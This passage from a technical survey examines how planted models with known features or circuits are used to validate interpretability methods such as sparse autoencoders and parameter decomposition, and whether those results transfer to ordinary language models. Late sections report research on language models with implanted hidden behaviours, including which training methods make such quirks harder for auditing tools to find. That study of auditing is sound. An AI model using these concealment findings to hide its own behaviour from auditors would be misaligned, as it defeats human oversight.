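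When Chanin added the oracle to the SCR test with 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, although SCR had seemed reasonable at that setting without the oracle. When the test removed 50 or more latents, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. One possible reason is that a good autoencoder represents the unwanted concept with a single latent, so removing dozens more mostly destroys other information, while a worse autoencoder spreads the concept over many latents, so removing more of them improves its score. SCR's correlation with quality at the usual setting also varied from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the planted dataset, although each variant had only one set of randomly generated tasks.

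Results on Gemma 2 2B agree with the planted data. Chanin tested autoencoders at intervals during training, and their TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents fell over time. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse. SCR scores with 10 latents also fell for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

The study also measured how much an autoencoder's score changes when the test is rerun with a different random seed. For probing with one latent, scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and its random-decoder control differed by 0.029 on this test. They averaged three runs, so the threshold doesn't apply exactly, but the near-tie could be partly due to noise in the test. A newer version of the test uses 113 datasets instead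 of five and can reliably detect a difference of 0.004. Repeating the comparison on the newer version would show more clearly how much the trained decoder helps.

SynthSAEBench's activations don't come from text or a language model, so Chanin could not check the tests that score descriptions of latents or edit a model's answers. The Sparse Transformer could help with both, since it processes real text and its MLP neurons are known. A tester could run these tests on the true neurons as an oracle and see whether they outscore every learned dictionary.

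### Decomposing the weights

Even a perfect dictionary of activations doesn't show how the network computes one feature from another. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into pieces that are each supposed to carry out one mechanism. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced the approach, assumes that mechanisms add up:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C,$$

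where $\theta$ contains all the network's weights and each $P_c$ is a piece of the same shape. Since any set of weights can be split in endless ways, the method adds two conditions. As few pieces as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each piece should be simple. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it reads a single combination of its inputs and writes in a single direction.

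A small example shows how these conditions select an answer. Suppose a matrix stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ can be split into its three columns, one per feature, or into its two rows. In both cases, the pieces each have rank one and add up to $W$. The row version has fewer pieces, but the second and third features each need both rows. If one feature is active at a time and all three are equally common, the row version needs 1.67 pieces per input on average, while the column version needs only one. The method therefore favors the columns, which are the planted features.

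*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested the original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), on three kinds of toy network. One stored more features than it had dimensions, as in this example. Another computed a larger number of simple functions than it had neurons, and a third spread each function over two layers. APD largely recovered pieces that corresponded to individual features or functions. The third case is particularly relevant to circuit discovery because a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer would capture only part of each mechanism.

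The ground truth is most certain for the network that stores features, because each input coordinate is one feature and its column of weights is known. In the other two networks, training determined how the computation is distributed across neurons. The researchers expected one component per function because of how they had defined the task, so a different decomposition would not necessarily be wrong.

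APD selects the pieces for each input with a gradient-based estimate of their importance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges that such estimates are only sometimes accurate, and the OR gate described earlier shows how badly they can fail. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the estimate with direct tests. A small auxiliary network gives each rank-one piece an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. Training then multiplies the piece by

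$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from zero to full. Training penalises both changes in the network's output and high importance values, so the auxiliary network learns to mark a piece as unimportant only if random changes to it do little harm.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) recovered the mechanisms of similar and slightly larger toy networks more accurately than APD. It also avoided APD's tendency to make the pieces too small. A cosine score would miss this error because it ignores length. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), SPD needs less computation and is less sensitive to training settings.

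*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) later adapted SPD to sequences of tokens and recovered the expected two steps of an induction circuit in a toy transformer. It also describes an alternative, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions in weight space by reconstructing the gradients from individual samples instead of the weights.

Random changes can still miss a rare harmful combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal.

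The survey reports that VPD split about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 rank-one pieces. The whole model has about 67 million weights, one to three orders of magnitude fewer than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have published large collections of sparse autoencoders. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by looking only for mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs.

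The language model that VPD decomposes has no planted mechanisms. Researchers can check that the pieces add up to the original weights and that removing the unimportant ones leaves the output unchanged, but they can't compare the pieces with known mechanisms. The only direct evidence that parameter decomposition finds the right mechanisms still comes from toy networks, which are much smaller and perform far simpler tasks.

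## What success or failure on planted models says about ordinary models

Researchers test methods on planted models because they want to use them on ordinary ones. They usually justify the step from one to the other by treating the planted model as an easy case. Gupta and colleagues write that if methods can't find the right circuits in InterpBench, "they will not give faithful results in SOTA language models" (state-of-the-art ones). Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that types of autoencoder that fail on SynthSAEBench "have little hope on real LLMs". Spelled out, the argument is:

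1. The planted model is easier than an ordinary model in every way that matters to the method.
2. A method that fails on an easier case also fails on a harder one.
3. The method failed on the planted model.
4. Therefore, the method will fail on ordinary models.

The argument applies only to failures, because a method that passes an easy test may still fail a hard one. Even then, each premise has exceptions.

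### Whether planted models are easier

Planted models are in some ways easier to analyze than ordinary models. Most InterpBench models are tiny and perform one task, and the features in SynthSAEBench are the kind of directions that sparse autoencoders are designed to find. But a planted model can also be harder to analyze, for reasons unrelated to its mechanism.

The models in InterpBench have unusually small gradients, which may be part of the reason that edge attribution patching (EAP) and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC there. A language model is often uncertain about the next token, so its gradients are less likely to vanish. A gradient method could therefore fail on InterpBench and still work on a language model.

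Small gradients can distort EAP's ranking of edges only if some shrink more than others, since halving every edge's score leaves the ranking unchanged. With the usual classification loss, a prompt on which the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 counts a hundred times as much as one with a probability of 0.9999, so a few uncertain prompts can determine the ranking. In subnetwork probing, weak gradients instead let the penalty on the circuit's size dominate.

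A tester could check this explanation on the InterpBench models that output numbers. Gupta and colleagues ran EAP on these models with the mean absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink as the error gets smaller. If the network's certainty is the problem, EAP should do relatively better on them. Training a new planted model and stopping earlier would test the explanation more directly.

Synthetic activations can also be more crowded than real ones. If $N$ random directions share $D$ dimensions, a typical direction overlaps with its nearest neighbour by roughly

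$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{D}}.$$

The overlap between features therefore depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. In SynthSAEBench, the overlap is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a language model with about 2,000 dimensions would need a billion features to reach the same overlap. With 6,000 dimensions, even ten trillion features would overlap by only about 0.1.

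Korznikov and colleagues' smaller benchmark has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, which makes it far more crowded, with a typical overlap of about a third. Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, would need more than $10^{50}$ random directions to reach that much overlap. An autoencoder could therefore fail on the benchmark because of interference that would never occur in Gemma. This comparison covers only accidental overlap, though, and related concepts in a language model may have directions much closer together than random ones.

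### Whether failure on an easy case implies failure on a harder one

Korznikov and colleagues make the same argument about their own benchmark. Three of the four types of autoencoder failed on it even though its features are independent of one another, so they conclude that "a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty".

Their results include an exception, although it involves how common the features are rather than how they are correlated. Making some features much more common than others, which is more realistic, reduced TopK's recovery from 99.9% of the features to 43% but raised BatchTopK's from 0.1% to between 7% and 9%.

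How difficult a planted model is also depends on which score is used. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more, every type of autoencoder learned directions closer to the planted ones. But weak features became harder to distinguish from interference, so the autoencoders got worse at detecting when a feature was active.

Inferring from planted models to ordinary ones is safest when the ordinary model contains the same structure as the planted one. For example, attribution patching's failure on OR gates will recur wherever a language model contains such a gate, however complicated the rest of the model is, and GPT-2 appears to contain several. A failure with a known cause supports a much more definite prediction than a low average score, because researchers can look for the same cause in the ordinary model.

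### Other explanations for a failure

The third premise is that the method failed, but a low score can also come from the settings, the answer key or the size of the dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the JumpReLU autoencoder for the synthetic data, including its starting threshold. They also rewrote the part of the Matryoshka autoencoder's loss that revives dead latents, which improved its results, especially when few latents were active. Had they kept the original loss, part of the Matryoshka autoencoder's apparent weakness would have come from the training recipe.

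A method can return an answer that differs from the planted one but is just as good. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that a sparse autoencoder's features are not the only possible decomposition of a model's activity. They cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that span the same subspaces. If the evidence determines only the subspace, scoring a method on whether it recovers the individual features will penalize it for a failure that no method could avoid.

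The recommended autoencoder for SynthSAEBench has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. With fewer latents than features, training to minimise reconstruction error encourages latents that mix features. Suppose one latent has to represent two perpendicular features of strength 1. Feature A is active in 20% of samples and feature B in 10%, and A is also active in half of the samples where B is active. If the latent points exactly along A, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it 22.5 degrees towards B reduces the error to about 0.08.

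Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider it fair to test autoencoders with too few latents for all the features, because autoencoders for language models face the same shortage. They therefore view imperfect recovery "not as a confound but as the target problem", and want autoencoders that learn clean features even when they can't learn all of them.

This is a sensible goal for people who design autoencoders, but it changes what a failure shows. A low score from a narrow autoencoder is evidence that the usual objective mixes features when latents are scarce, which is probably true in language models as well. It doesn't show that the same objective would fail with enough latents. Training a second autoencoder with 16,384 latents would help separate the effect of width from other problems, such as hierarchy among the features.

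### A diagnostic order

When a method fails on a planted model, the tester can look for the cause by asking the following questions in order.

1. **Is the target unique?** On a small version of the model, search for other circuits or dictionaries that fit the evidence equally well. If there are any, accept all of them or score only what they have in common.

2. **Is it recoverable?** Look for any practical method that finds the planted answer from the same evidence. If none does, simplify the model until one succeeds.

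3. **Does an oracle pass?** Score the planted answer itself. A perfect dictionary lost to several trained autoencoders on the SCR test, and one planted circuit in InterpBench fails under mean ablation. In both cases the score needs fixing before it can count against a method.

4. **Does more data or another optimiser help?** Train for longer, change the settings and try several random starts. Also start once from the planted answer, to see whether training stays there. If one of these changes works, the original recipe was at fault.

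5. **Does the failure persist across constructions?** Plant the same mechanism in another way, or in a network with a different architecture. If the method then succeeds, look for an artefact in the first model, such as unusually small gradients.

Uniqueness, recoverability and the oracle come first because they concern the test, and no improvement to the method can repair a faulty test.

BatchTopK failed on the dataset with equally common features, although TopK recovered almost all of them. The target was therefore recoverable, and it was also unique, because an activation in that dataset normally has only one possible code. An oracle would pass, because the score was the similarity to the planted directions. This leaves BatchTopK's objective or its training at fault, and starting the training from the planted directions would help to show which. BatchTopK also missed most of the features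 in another dataset, where their frequencies differed.

### How much a result should change the odds

Even after these checks, a result on a planted model is only evidence, not proof, of whether a method works on ordinary models. The strength of that evidence depends on how often methods that work on ordinary models pass the planted test, and how often methods that don't work on them also pass.

As an illustration, suppose there is an even chance that a method works on ordinary models. Suppose also that it would pass with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.5 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it works after a failure is

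$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.17.$$

The same calculation for a pass gives 0.64. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass here, and to that extent the easier-case argument is right. The full argument requires every working method to pass, in which case a failure would lower the probability to zero.

The next table shows how the result changes with the two rates. All of these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates.

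| Situation | Pass rate if the method works | Pass rate if it doesn't | Probability after a failure | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable test | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Artefacts make good methods fail | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Artefacts help bad methods pass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Test that bad methods rarely pass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Small gradients are an artefact that can make good methods fail. If working methods pass with probability 0.6, a failure hardly changes the starting probability of 0.5 that a method works. Repeating the test on a second planted model helps only if that model has different artefacts. Two failures lower the probability to 0.39 if the results are independent, but the second failure adds very little evidence if the same artefact caused both.

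The opposite problem affects language models with implanted behaviours. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, by comparing each model's activations with those of the original model on seemingly unrelated text. An AI agent given these differences could identify what the model had been trained to do far better than an agent that could only observe its behaviour. The traces overwhelmed those of ordinary chat training. A method that detects such strong traces may not detect a behaviour that arose during normal training, so passing this test is weak evidence that the method would work on an ordinary model.

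Testers can roughly estimate how often bad methods pass by deliberately testing some, such as autoencoders with random or shuffled decoders. Estimating how often good methods pass is harder because it requires methods already known to work on ordinary models.

### Evidence that feature-learning results transfer

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on SynthSAEBench do transfer, because five patterns from language models also appear on the synthetic data:

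- Matryoshka autoencoders are good at detecting concepts although they reconstruct activations poorly.
- Matching pursuit reconstructs well but is poor at detecting concepts.
- Autoencoders detect concepts less well than classifiers trained on labels.
- Allowing more active latents reduces missed detections but adds false ones.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well.

These matches make it more plausible that the benchmark captures the relevant properties of ordinary models. But researchers knew all five patterns before the benchmark existed, so none was a blind prediction. At least one pattern also depends on how the autoencoders are trained, since Matryoshka came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own autoencoders on the same benchmark.

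Checking a new prediction would be a stronger test. If matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps in language models as it does on synthetic data, its advantage in reconstruction should be largest in models with few dimensions. Researchers could check this without knowing any model's true features.

Chanin compared planted and ordinary models more directly when auditing the SAEBench tests. The SCR test with 500 latents showed the same fault on both kinds of model. For TPP with 500 latents, the problem was clear only in the results on Gemma 2 2B. On the planted data, TPP scores rose with the accuracy of the directions but fell with the accuracy of the activity (a rank correlation of −0.49). Someone who had only the planted data and cared mainly about directions might have kept using the test.

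In the audit, Chanin also compared four similar versions of the Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the versions from random variation, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. Small improvements on planted data may therefore be impossible to confirm on a language model with current tests, even if they are real. Chanin also acknowledges that a test can pass every check on planted data and still be misleading on a language model.

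### Evidence that circuit-discovery results transfer

For circuits, the best evidence that planted models resemble ordinary ones is that ACDC had similar effects on strictly trained networks and natural networks of the same size. Networks trained without the strictness loss resembled the natural ones slightly more. Gupta and colleagues consider this difference too small to support a conclusion, but it may be a sign that controlling the mechanism more tightly makes networks somewhat less realistic.

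*MIB* tested ten circuit-discovery methods on indirect object identification in one planted model and two language models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. If results on the planted model transfer to the language models, the methods should rank in a similar order on all three. The table gives rank correlations based on the published scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Models compared | All ten methods | Without exact edge testing |
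|---|---|---|
| Planted model and GPT-2 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Planted model and Qwen-2.5 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Exact edge testing has a large effect on how well the method rankings agree across models, because it came last on the planted model and first on GPT-2. But it did much worse than the gradient methods on Qwen-2.5, so its failure on the planted model did predict a problem on one of the ordinary models. Without it, the rankings on the two language models agree closely, and the ranking on the planted model agrees only moderately with each of them.

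This is weak evidence because it covers one planted model and at most ten methods, several of which are variants of each other. Some of the disagreement could also come from the scores, which measure overlap with the known circuit on the planted model but faithfulness on the language models.

### Transfer between planted models

For language models with implanted behaviours, a result on one planted model often doesn't carry over to another, and researchers can check this before asking whether it carries over to ordinary models. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method that made quirks easiest to find often differed between quirks and between architectures. Generating the training data differently also changed how easy the same quirk was to find, even when the models showed it equally often.

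*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training to make the traces more realistic. This does not reliably make a planted quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons, Szablewski and colleagues added an equal amount of unrelated data and tested the models with activation oracles. The quirk became substantially harder to find in two cases and easier in two, and it was about as hard to find as before in the other four.

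Training a new model to imitate one with the quirk had a more consistent effect, making the quirk harder to find in every family of models. The effect was strongest when the imitated model had learned the quirk through preference training, which rewards one answer over another. In that case, the oracles succeeded in only 5.6% of attempts.

The investigator's tools can also make the test unrealistic. The methods generally worked best when the investigator could compare the trained model with the original, but someone studying an ordinary model usually has no version that differs only in the behaviour of interest. For one quirk, the training method greatly affected the oracles' success with this comparison but had almost no effect without it.

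Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a result from one model means little on its own, and that developers should test each method on models built in many different ways and adjusted to show the behaviour equally often. If a method succeeds on all of them, its success is less likely to depend on one artefact. But several constructions can share a flaw, so the models also have to vary in the features that distinguish planted models from ordinary ones.

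### Properties nobody has planted

A planted model contains only the complications its builder thought of. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may have "unknown unknowns" that their benchmark leaves out. Some real features may not be single directions. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

Hu and colleagues report that when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that differs between inputs. An important head may therefore appear unimportant during circuit discovery. A planted circuit without such compensation doesn't test whether a method can cope with it.

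An experiment on mice suggests how to do so. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, this activity soon recovered there, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. These results showed that either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. A builder could plant two groups of components with the same relationship, then check whether a method discovers both groups and the connection between them.

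Researchers can only plant a property they already know about, and they learn about such properties mainly by studying ordinary networks, so planted models can't replace that work. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that planted models could help with it if researchers compare how autoencoders train on a language model with how they train on synthetic data built under different assumptions. If autoencoders behave differently on the language model than on any of the synthetic data, the synthetic data lack some property of the language model.

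### The case for better planted models

Some researchers hope that better planted models could eventually provide most of the validation. When a method is tested only on an ordinary model, critics can doubt the result for any number of reasons. With a realistic planted model, they could question only whether it is realistic enough. Builders could then gradually make the model more realistic by adding several tasks to one network, planting redundancy and correcting artefacts as testers find them.

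The main doubt is that builders have to trade realism for certainty about the mechanism. They can't be sure that a realistically trained network learned the mechanism they intended, but forcing it to learn that mechanism makes the training less realistic, and perhaps the mechanism too. The Sparse Transformer is a partial compromise because researchers know which neurons are active but still have to infer what they mean.

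A second doubt is that when developers tune a method on planted models, its score can rise because it exploits exact zeros, artificial training traces or some other regularity that ordinary models lack. Developers should therefore test the method on planted models that they have not seen, preferably built by someone else in a different way. They should also use it to predict how an ordinary model will behave on new inputs or after an intervention, and check whether the prediction is right.
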